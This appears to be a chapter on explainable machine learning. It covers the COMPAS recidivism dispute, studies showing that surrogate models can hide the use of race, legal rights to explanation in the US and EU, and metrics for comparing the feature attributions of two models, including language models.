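COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software that turns criminal records and questionnaire answers into scores from 1 to 10, which American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its maker, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores that it had obtained from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. ProPublica labelled every score of 5 or more "higher" and fitted a logistic regression to these labels for 6,172 defendants. The features were race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the defendant was arrested again within two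 years.

The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by $e^{0.477}=1.61$. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for the other features. For a separate score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77%.

The 45% relative difference matches the fitted coefficients for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend within two years. His predicted chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. If he instead has five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, so the relative difference shrinks to 26%.

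This regression has the form of a global surrogate, but one of its features is later arrests, which COMPAS can't use because they happen after it produces the score. ProPublica included them to compare defendants who later had the same outcome, which makes sense in a study of fairness but not in a reconstruction of the formula.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin reads the regression as a claim about how COMPAS works. She objects that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) gives the detailed argument, which starts with age.

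Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the violence score as a weighted sum of five terms: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of noncompliance, such as offending while on probation. If that is right, people with no record who have just had their first arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, and these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. Rudin and colleagues plotted them and found a bent line, which fell by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22 but by only 0.026 points a year after 48. The general score had a similar but milder bend.

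ProPublica's regression treats everyone between 25 and 45 as the same age. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the general score falls by about 0.87 points over those twenty years. If black defendants in this band were four years younger on average than white ones, their scores would be about 0.17 points higher because of age alone, and the regression would attribute that difference to race.

Rudin and colleagues looked for a direct effect of race. They subtracted their estimated age curve from the general score, then predicted the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. The table shows each model's root mean square error.

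| Model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are known, but the numbers don't quite support this. Omitting race from the linear model raises the squared error by about 0.0125. By the formula given earlier, this increase equals the squared coefficient of race times the variance in race that the other features don't explain. A yes-or-no feature has a variance of at most 0.25, so if race is a single yes-or-no column, its coefficient must be at least about 0.22. For a defendant under 33, that changes the model's prediction as much as being four years younger does.

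Adding race also reduced the error in all four models of the violence score. Rudin and colleagues rightly point out that an accurate model with race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race. Race could instead be a proxy for an input missing from the data. By the same reasoning, COMPAS might still use race even if a model without it is almost equally accurate.

### Northpointe's account

According to equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias*, race is not a data element in the COMPAS assessment. If so, COMPAS does not rely on race in the causal sense, because it has no race input to change. It could still use other answers as proxies for race.

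Outsiders have to take the company's word for this, and its descriptions of COMPAS are hard to reconcile. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 items critics had counted assess a defendant's needs. Rudin and colleagues count as many as 26 questionnaire items used in the violence score alone. Both numbers could be right if the company counts a group of related questions as one input.

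Northpointe employees Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza also replied to the argument about age. They called the formula in the practitioners' guide an informal description and wrote that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had suspected. Jackson and Mendoza's reply makes Rudin and colleagues' criticism of the three age bands more convincing.

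The researchers had reported that COMPAS seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. In another correction, Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the general score. Their first result may therefore have come partly from counting charges instead of arrests.

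### ProPublica's replies

Northpointe criticised ProPublica's regression as badly specified. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that the regression was meant to test whether race was related to high scores after controlling for other variables, not to predict who would reoffend. The reporters found a gap that those variables couldn't explain.

This is a fair defence against the charge that they had misdescribed the formula, because a claim about association can be made without knowing how COMPAS works. But the defendants must still be comparable, and two men of 26 and 44 with the same record are not comparable if COMPAS scores them differently because of their ages. The replies don't address this problem because they came two years before Rudin and colleagues first published their analysis of age.

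### Why the recorded scores cannot settle the dispute

Better age data would help, but most of the questionnaire would still be missing. Rudin and colleagues compared the items behind each part of COMPAS with the public records:

| Part of COMPAS | Items in the data | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violence |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violence |
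| Work and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

The data therefore contain only 4 of the 26 items behind the general score, and 11 of the 26 behind the violence score.

One question on the questionnaire is how hard it is for the defendant to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. Suppose that answering "hard" adds one point to the score and that, among defendants of the same age and record, 60% of black defendants and 40% of white defendants give this answer. A regression without this question would give race a coefficient of 0.2 points. A formula that ignored the question and added 0.2 points for every black defendant would produce the same coefficient. Scores within each group would vary differently under the two formulas, but other answers missing from the regression could account for that difference.

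Collecting data on more defendants with the same columns would not distinguish the two formulas. For the same reason, the certificate of feature reliance described earlier is valid only when the data contain all the black box's inputs. Rudin and colleagues make this criticism of two other attempts to reconstruct COMPAS from ProPublica's data, even though they think one of those attempts used the right kind of model. To settle the question, researchers would need the formula itself or permission to run the software on altered questionnaires.

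A mistake about the features also leads to the wrong remedy. If COMPAS has no race input, demanding that race be removed from it would change nothing and could distract from errors that do affect people. An earlier version of the paper, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after a mistake in his COMPAS form. He couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score because he didn't know how COMPAS calculated it. Such mistakes may be common. If each of 130 answers had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

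### Unequal outcomes

COMPAS makes different errors for black and white defendants, whichever features it uses. ProPublica measured this separately from the regression:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Given a higher score, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Given a low score, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
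| Arrested again, among those given a higher score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows, and Northpointe emphasised the last one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both were right, because they measured different things, which can't both be equal across groups with different re-arrest rates.

The arithmetic is short. Let $p$ be the share of a group that police arrest again, $t$ the share of those people who had a higher score, and $v$ the share of people with higher scores who are arrested again. The false positive rate, which is the second row of the table, is then

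$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t.$$

If $v$ and $t$ were the same for both groups, the false positive rates would still differ in proportion to $p/(1-p)$. That ratio is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so black defendants who were not arrested again would get higher scores 1.6 times as often as white defendants who were not arrested again. The actual ratio is 1.9, mainly because $t$ is higher for black defendants, at 72% compared with 52%.

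The formula contains no features, so unequal error rates are weak evidence of whether a model uses race. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. This weakens the error rates as evidence of how COMPAS works, but it doesn't make them acceptable. ProPublica quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman as saying that such a system might be unbiased for the person passing sentence but biased for the defendant.

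The choice of what to predict can also be unfair. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of re-arrest but biased as a measure of reoffending, because social biases affect who gets arrested. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, a model can predict arrests accurately and still exaggerate how many crimes black defendants will commit, even without race as an input.

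### Law students and a misleading surrogate

Nobody outside the company can check which features COMPAS uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani avoided that problem by building a model they could read. Their theorems show that a surrogate can closely match a model while leaving out a prohibited feature the model uses. Their experiment tested whether seeing such a surrogate would lead people to trust the model.

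They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail by American state courts between 1990 and 2009. First they asked 47 law students which of 37 features a bail model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier from nested if-then rules that used race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. For example, one rule rated black male defendants who paid no rent as risky, while rent made no difference for everyone else. The classifier predicted the real outcome correctly in 83.3% of held-out cases.

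Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main study. Each saw either the classifier or one of three surrogates, assigned at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and failures to appear | Prediction fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
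| Surrogate with both pairs | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the desired pair | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were small. The percentages fit 1 student out of 11, 1 out of 10, 7 out of 10 and 8 out of 9, so the groups add up to 40 students, one short of the reported total. If those counts are right, an exact test shows that a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows would occur by chance alone about once in a thousand times. But the size of the effect is uncertain. With 8 out of 9, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 52% to almost 100%.

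The difference between 70% and 88% means much less. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that the desired features made the last surrogate more convincing, but two more favourable answers in the other group would have eliminated the difference. There is better evidence that students distrusted the model when they saw race and gender and mostly trusted it when they didn't, and their written reasons were consistent with this.

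They would not have noticed the problem from the fidelity scores, because the surrogate with only the desired pair scored just 0.7 percentage points lower than the one with both pairs. That is about 56 more disagreements with the model in roughly 8,000 test cases. Anyone who wants a model to pass a review can also choose such a surrogate on purpose.

The researchers had told every participant that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but most of the students who saw no mention of race still trusted the model. Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". Those names would be more accurate, but they may not prevent this trust any better than the warning did.

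Letting people ask questions may work better. The other six students could explore several explanations of the same classifier, including ones that showed how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to estimate the benefit, and the method helps only if someone thinks to ask about the right feature.

The study has other limits. The participants were law students, not judges, and saying yes in an online survey is easier than deploying a model in a court. The study also doesn't show how often ordinary surrogates leave out race, because the researchers designed theirs to do so. But it does show that people can draw the wrong conclusion from a surrogate that agrees with the model in 98% of cases.

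### Surrogates as idealisations

Some philosophers think that critics of surrogates ask for too much. Scientists often use models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but it still explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that the same standard should apply to explanations of black boxes, so that a false explanation is acceptable if its distortions make it a successful idealisation.

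Sullivan discusses the philosopher Will Fleisher's argument that methods such as LIME are minimalist idealisations, a term from Michael Strevens's account of scientific explanation. Such an idealisation keeps the factors that make a difference to the result and distorts only those that don't. For example, the ideal gas law can ignore interactions between particles at low pressure and high temperature because they hardly affect the gas. By this argument, a linear surrogate can misrepresent most of a black box's computation and still correctly identify high debt as the main reason for refusing a loan.

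That is a reasonable answer to the claim that surrogates are bad simply because they are inaccurate. If a lender's model uses forty features and thirty of them barely affect any decision, a tree that omits those thirty is probably more useful than a complete description. But this defence holds only if the surrogate keeps the features that substantially affect the model's decisions.

Sullivan considers several ways to test this. One is to require that the surrogate and the black box give the same output for every input, or at least for a large enough share of them. She notes that this doesn't reveal whether the surrogate has found the reasons for the decisions. Another, which she calls elimination, looks at the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant to a decision. Removing any of them from the black box's input should leave its decision the same:

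$$f(X-Y)=f(X)\quad\text{for every set } Y \text{ of features treated as irrelevant.}$$

The surrogate with only the desired pair agrees with the bail classifier in 98.2% of cases, so it does well on the looser version of the first test, but it fails elimination. For example, if a 25-year-old man earns a low wage, pays no rent and has no earlier felony, the classifier rates him as risky only if he is black. Race decides his case, so a surrogate that leaves it out distorts something that makes a difference.

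The same surrogate might pass elimination for a different defendant whose race doesn't affect the decision. It might also work well for a court administrator who only wants to estimate how many people the classifier will rate as risky. Sullivan rightly puts the purpose of an explanation first. The students wanted to decide whether the model was fit to use, so they needed to know whether race affected its decisions.

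This approach is harder to apply to COMPAS. Elimination can detect that a surrogate has left out an important feature, but it doesn't test the features included. ProPublica's regression could therefore wrongly include race and still pass the elimination test. A minimalist idealisation should also contain no more features than it needs, which would rule out a spurious race term. But researchers can't apply either requirement without running the COMPAS software. The regression may be a bad idealisation of the formula even if it summarises well how scores differ between groups.

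Sullivan gives a Dutch example that resembles both cases. To save computing time, the health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. This shifted blame from highways to farms, which shows that a model can be accurate enough in general and still distort the comparison people care about. The institute later removed the simplification.

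She concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations, and she knew of no experiment that captured the elimination test. So the idealisation reply explains when a wrong surrogate would be harmless, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate is harmless.

### Laws that require the actual reasons

Someone who has been refused a loan or a phone contract usually wants the reasons for that decision, and in some places the law requires the company to give them. In the United States, the official interpretation of Regulation B, described earlier, limits a lender's stated reasons to factors "actually considered or scored". The lender must give the real reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, but doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

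The rule has no exception for surrogates with high fidelity, such as the one based on prepaid phones. A lender that relied on a surrogate would still have to show that the surrogate named the features the model used.

The interpretation also describes how a lender with a points-based score can choose which reasons to give. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. These methods can identify different main reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for debt. People who only just passed average 25 for income and 18 for debt, while all applicants average 40 and 22. Debt is the larger shortfall by the first method (8 points against 5), but income is the larger by the second (20 against 12).

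If the baseline is the average of all applicants, the shortfall is the linear attribution described earlier with its sign reversed. The interpretation accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results. This standard is useful for a simple scorecard, but a model made of several hundred decision trees doesn't assign separate points to income and debt, so a lender first has to choose an attribution method.

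The CFPB withdrew its circular on complex algorithms but did not repeal Regulation B or the official interpretation, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. They no longer have an explicit statement of how the bureau applied that duty to black-box models.

These credit rules do not cover criminal justice. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required reports that contain COMPAS scores to carry a written warning about the scores' limitations. According to Rudin and colleagues, the warning has to mention that the company's claim of secrecy prevents disclosure of how COMPAS weighs the factors. Defendants therefore do not learn the reasons for their scores from the warning.

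European data protection law goes further for automated decisions. In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough.

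The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is close to the causal meaning of feature reliance, and a surrogate can easily get it wrong. A surrogate based on prepaid phones would imply that switching to a phone contract would have changed the decision, even though the black box would still have refused her. The safe way to make such a statement is to run the black box itself on the changed data.

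Even a true explanation can leave out the most important reason. Sullivan points out that explanations meant to help people reverse a decision tend to mention only what those people can change. If race made the biggest difference to a decision, advice to pay off some debt could be accurate and still hide the discrimination.

The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming that its formula is a trade secret. If the company believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. An authority with access to the inputs and the formula could check whether a surrogate names the features the formula uses, which outsiders have never been able to do for COMPAS.

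Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include many that assess creditworthiness and some that assess the risk of reoffending. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't specify that these elements must be the features the model relied on, so it is less clear than the American rule about whether a surrogate would be acceptable.

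The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. An amendment then postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The December 2027 date covers the list of systems that Article 86 refers to. The right applies only to decisions involving those systems, so people probably can't count on it before then.

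## Scoring the agreement between two models' attributions

An auditor who can run both a black box and its surrogate can check whether they rely on the same features by comparing their attributions, instead of guessing from their predictions. DFKI's catalogue describes a procedure that explains both models on the same inputs and then measures how similar the explanations are. The result is the surrogate's attribution fidelity.

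Both sets of attributions must come from the same method, because different methods often disagree about a single model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six methods to the same predictions. For a network that sorts news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. If an auditor explained the black box with SHAP and the surrogate with LIME, she couldn't tell how much of the disagreement came from the models.

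The settings have to match too, including the reference data and the choice between independent and conditional values. A common mistake with linear surrogates is to compare their coefficients directly with the black box's interventional Shapley values, because the coefficients are already available. The auditor should first convert them into attributions, $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$.

### Five scores and a worked example

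Suppose she averages the size of each feature's attributions over many applicants, and scales the averages so that they add up to 1:

| Feature | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Debt | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Loan length | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Age of account | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The simplest score is the overlap between the two lists of top features. Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values*, introduced a version called Top j Similarity. If $T_k$ is the set of a model's $k$ most important features, the overlap is

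$$\frac{|T_k(f)\cap T_k(g)|}{k}.$$

The black box's top two features are late payments and debt, and the surrogate's are late payments and income, so the top-2 overlap is 1/2.

Sign agreement is stricter because it counts a shared feature only if the feature pushes the output in the same direction in both models. The importances in the table have no signs, so the auditor must compute this score from individual applicants' attributions. If late payments raised an applicant's predicted risk in the black box but lowered it in the surrogate, the top-2 sign agreement would be zero.

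Spearman's rank correlation uses the order of all the features. With $d_j$ as the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks, and no ties,

$$1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times14}{5\times24}=0.30.$$

Cosine similarity uses the values themselves. If $a$ and $b$ are the two columns of the table,

$$\frac{\sum_j a_jb_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}=\frac{0.22}{\sqrt{0.285\times0.265}}=0.80.$$

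The fifth score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), comes from the evaluation of search engines. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check whether a fast surrogate for an engineering simulation preserves the ranking of SHAP importances. To compute it, the auditor divides the black box's importance for each feature by $\log_2(\text{position}+1)$, where position is the feature's place in the surrogate's ranking, and adds up the results. She then divides this total by the total that the black box's own ranking would give. In this example, the score is 0.679/0.727, or 0.93. Saves and colleagues average this with the score for the two models swapped, which is also 0.93 here.

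The scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize debt's fall from second place to last. That fall contributes 9 of the 14 in the sum of squared rank differences used for Spearman's correlation. It lowers the cosine much less, because late payments alone contribute 0.14 of the 0.22 in the numerator. NDCG is high because late payments stay in first place, where the divisor is smallest.

| Score | Value | Average for a random assignment | Claim it supports |
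|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 0.40 | The models have the same main reasons |
| Spearman | 0.30 | 0 | The models rank all the features similarly |
| Cosine | 0.80 | 0.73 | The models divide the credit in similar proportions |
| NDCG | 0.93 | 0.83 | Features that matter to one model rank high in the other |

The third column shows the average score if the surrogate's five values were assigned to the features at random. The cosine and NDCG are high, but they are unimpressive compared with these averages.

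The choice of score depends on the claim. An American lender has to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and top-k overlap and sign agreement most closely match that requirement. They are also close to what practitioners look at. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said that different top features would count as a disagreement, 19 mentioned the direction of the effects, and 18 mentioned the order of the top features.

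None of these scores is suitable for checking a single prohibited feature. Suppose a bail model gives previous convictions an importance of 0.70, age 0.20 and race 0.10, and its surrogate gives them 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The cosine similarity is 0.99, although the surrogate leaves out race. A reviewer who cares about race should compare the two models' attributions for race directly.

Averaging over applicants can also hide cases where the two models' attributions differ. If they differ for a customer the bank refused, a high average doesn't help explain the refusal to her. *Unifying VXAI* calls the mean similarity over all inputs the most natural summary, but it also lists the minimum, which shows the worst case.

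The auditor can also compare counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different decision. DFKI cites work that treats similar counterfactuals as a sign that two models have similar decision boundaries. For a customer with a late payment and a prepaid phone, the black box's counterfactual would remove the late payment, while the phone-based surrogate's would change the phone. This comparison is easy to explain to a customer. Its weakness is that a customer usually has many counterfactuals, so a search that involves chance could find different ones for two models with identical boundaries.

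### Chance floors and repeat-measurement ceilings

The worked example has only five features, so chance often produces scores like these. A random ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.30 or more with the black box's ranking 34% of the time. An auditor with thousands of applicants can estimate the average agreement much more precisely, but she still needs to know the chance floor, which is the score two unrelated explanations would get.

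Randomly shuffling attributions across features can set the baseline for agreement too low. If nearly all credit models give late payments more weight than loan length, two models will usually agree to some extent even if neither imitates the other. A stricter baseline is the agreement between the black box's attributions for one applicant and the surrogate's for a different applicant, because it includes agreement that doesn't depend on the applicant.

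*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a floor of this kind for 16 language models and 100 documents. By one gradient-based estimate, the rank correlation between word pieces' influence in one model and the consensus of the other models was 0.77. The correlation was only 0.03 with a different document as the reference, so almost all the agreement was specific to the text being scored.

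There is also a limit at the top. LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, and some hosted models give slightly different outputs each time, so even a perfect surrogate may not score 1. Chlenski and colleagues calculate this ceiling by treating each measured attribution as a stable signal with independent random noise added. If two runs of the same method on model $M$ have a correlation of $\rho_M$, the signal accounts for a share $\rho_M$ of the measured variance, and

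$$r^2(\text{measured})=\rho_S\,\rho_T\;r^2(\text{signal})\le\rho_S\,\rho_T,$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the surrogate and its target, and $r^2$ is the squared correlation between their attributions. If both repeat correlations are 0.9, the ceiling is 0.81, and a score of 0.75 is nearly as good as possible. The formula requires the errors in the two models to be independent, which may be false if the auditor uses the same random copies for both.

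### Grouping correlated features

Correlated features can make two models look more different than they are. In an earlier example, the black box was $x_1+x_2$, the surrogate was $2x_1$, and the two features had a correlation of 0.999. The surrogate's R squared was 0.9995, but the cosine between the coefficient vectors (1, 1) and (2, 0) was only 0.71. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two agencies' versions of the same credit score, most people would say that the models use the same information. An auditor who treats the two scores as one feature will find almost complete agreement.

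She should change the whole group of features at once instead of adding up their separate effects. In the earlier case of the late payment and the court judgment, the separate effects add up to zero, but deleting both reverses the decision.

Grouping columns is clearly right when they are parts of one feature. For example, software often turns a category such as type of employment into several yes-or-no columns, one for each type. Saves and colleagues object that this splits up features that belong together and so distorts their Shapley values.

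In other cases, grouping features can hide the error the audit is meant to find. If late payments and prepaid phones form one group, a rule based on late payments and a surrogate based on phones will get a perfect agreement score. A reviewer who grouped race with postcode couldn't tell which of them a model used. The auditor should therefore choose groups before seeing the scores, put two features together only if readers would regard them as the same reason, and report the ungrouped scores too.

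### Eleven language models compared in pairs

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta carried out the most thorough study of this kind on language models, to find out when researchers can use an open model to explain a closed one. They compared four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four versions of Llama, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which makes 55 pairs. None of the models was trained to copy another.

Each BoolQ prompt contains instructions, a passage and a question whose answer is true or false. For model $M$ and prompt $x$, the researchers computed the log-odds

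$$\ell_M(x)=\log P_M(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P_M(\text{false}\mid x).$$

They then applied leave-one-out ablation to every sentence, including those in the instructions and the question. With $x_{\setminus i}$ as the prompt without segment $i$, that segment's attribution is

$$\Delta\ell_M(x,i)=\ell_M(x)-\ell_M(x_{\setminus i}).$$

For a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity are

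$$F_{\text{pred}}=r^2(\ell_S,\ell_T),\qquad F_{\text{attr}}=r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\Delta\ell_T),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The first covers 3,270 prompts and the second 27,516 deletions.

The squared correlation ignores differences in scale, which is useful here because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of Llama 3.1-8B stay below 10. It is stricter than the cosine in that it compares deviations from the average. For the five loan features, the squared correlation is only 0.07, while the cosine is 0.80. Squaring also removes the sign, so two models with exactly opposite attributions would score 1.

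The table gives the median over the 55 pairs for each test. In ANLI, a model decides whether one statement follows from another. In WinoGrande, it chooses which of two options fills a gap in a sentence, and in RACE it answers multiple-choice reading questions. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their figures are RV coefficients, a generalisation of $r^2$, and aren't directly comparable with the others.

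| Test | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, by sentence | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, by word | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.531 | 0.308 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.443 | 0.265 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.520 | 0.291 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 |

Seven tests of 55 pairs give 385 comparisons, and prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of them. Individual pairs varied widely around the medians. On BoolQ sentences, attribution fidelity ranged from 0.031 to 0.826, with the highest figure for two closely related models, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B.

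Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced attribution fidelity by more than half. The open models give the same output every time, and their median fell just as sharply, from 0.399 to 0.165, so noise can't explain the drop. Two models can therefore score well on sentences without responding to the same words.

Agreement also depends on the type of change. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the instructions in 400 ANLI prompts with ten alternatives. The average $r^2$ between two models was 0.480 for their answers but 0.092 for how much their answers shifted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on the answers ($r^2$ = 0.840) but hardly at all on the shifts ($r^2$ = 0.095).

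### The floor and ceiling on BoolQ

To find the floor, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among similar segments and recomputed the score. They repeated this 100 times for each pair, with increasingly strict definitions of "similar":

| Segments that exchange attributions | All segments | Passage sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| None (the actual score) | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Same role and position in the prompt | 0.000 | 0.000 |
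| Also the same correct answer | 0.086 | 0.010 |
| Also the same answer from each model | 0.175 | 0.017 |

The strictest floor, 0.175, is more than a third of the actual score, and nearly all of it comes from the question. Deleting the question moves both models away from whichever answer they gave, so their attributions for it agree even if they use the passage quite differently. With passage sentences alone, the floor almost disappears but the score falls only to 0.404, so 0.404 is the better estimate of how far two models' attributions agree on the evidence.

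Every model was run five times to estimate the ceiling on agreement. The open models gave identical results each time. The correlation between two runs was 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1, so the ceiling for that pair is 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913, the lowest of the 55 pairs. Correcting each pair for its ceiling raises the median agreement only from 0.451 to 0.455, so random variation between runs is not why the models disagree.

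Rank correlations were less stable. Two runs of GPT-4o had a Spearman correlation of only 0.869 because many sentences have almost no effect, so their order changes from run to run. This is a good reason not to rely on Spearman alone when most features are unimportant.

Repeat runs can also miss slower changes. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five runs, but their correlation with results from about two months earlier was 0.925. The company had evidently changed the model or its serving setup. An auditor who validates a surrogate for a hosted model may have to repeat the validation a few months later.

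Missing data are a bigger problem. The hosted models return probabilities for only the 19 most likely first words or word pieces. When a model gives "true" a probability close to 1, "false" can drop off the list, leaving the log-odds unknown. The researchers excluded such cases on BoolQ, which removed about a quarter of the segments for a typical pair that included GPT-4.1. When they instead substituted an extreme value for the missing ones, median attribution fidelity between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. They argue convincingly that this drop is an artefact, because the substituted values accounted for most of the variance. Still, the published figures exclude the cases in which the hosted models gave one answer the highest probabilities.

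### Why the gap depends on the answers

Much of the prediction fidelity on BoolQ arises because most of the models usually answer correctly, so it does not by itself show that language models agree on answers more than on reasons.

Suppose two models have average log-odds of +2 on prompts whose answer is true and −2 on the rest, with equal numbers of each. Each model's log-odds vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The covariance between the models is 4 and each has a variance of 5, so $r=0.8$ and $r^2=0.64$. Yet the correlation is zero among prompts with the same answer, because the models mostly agree on the answer but not on which prompts are easy or hard. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for the same prompt, so the constant +2 or −2 cancels out.

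Chlenski and colleagues therefore recomputed both scores for each answer separately:

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Answer is true, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Answer is false, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

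The gap mostly closes within one answer, and it reverses when both models are also right. The reversal shouldn't be taken at face value either, because requiring both models to be right removes all the log-odds on one side of zero, and restricting the range this way tends to lower a correlation. So the study doesn't establish whether models generally agree more on answers or on attributions. The safer finding is that a typical pair has an attribution fidelity of about 0.4 to 0.6 on BoolQ sentences, well above the floor and well below the ceiling.

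Across the 55 pairs, prediction fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.94 with attribution fidelity, so the models that best matched a target's answers also tended to match its attributions best. A researcher could use prediction fidelity to pick the most promising open model as a surrogate, but not to estimate how closely that model's attributions will match the target's.

This may not hold for more complicated tasks. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, used small open models to trace why AI agents took particular actions, such as cancelling a flight reservation. The small models that agreed more often with the agent's action did not consistently produce better attributions. However, the researchers scored the attributions against human-checked annotations of the relevant evidence rather than the agent's own attributions.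 An agent may act on something the annotators considered irrelevant, so this result is only indirect evidence about how faithful the attributions are to the agent.

### Attention patterns

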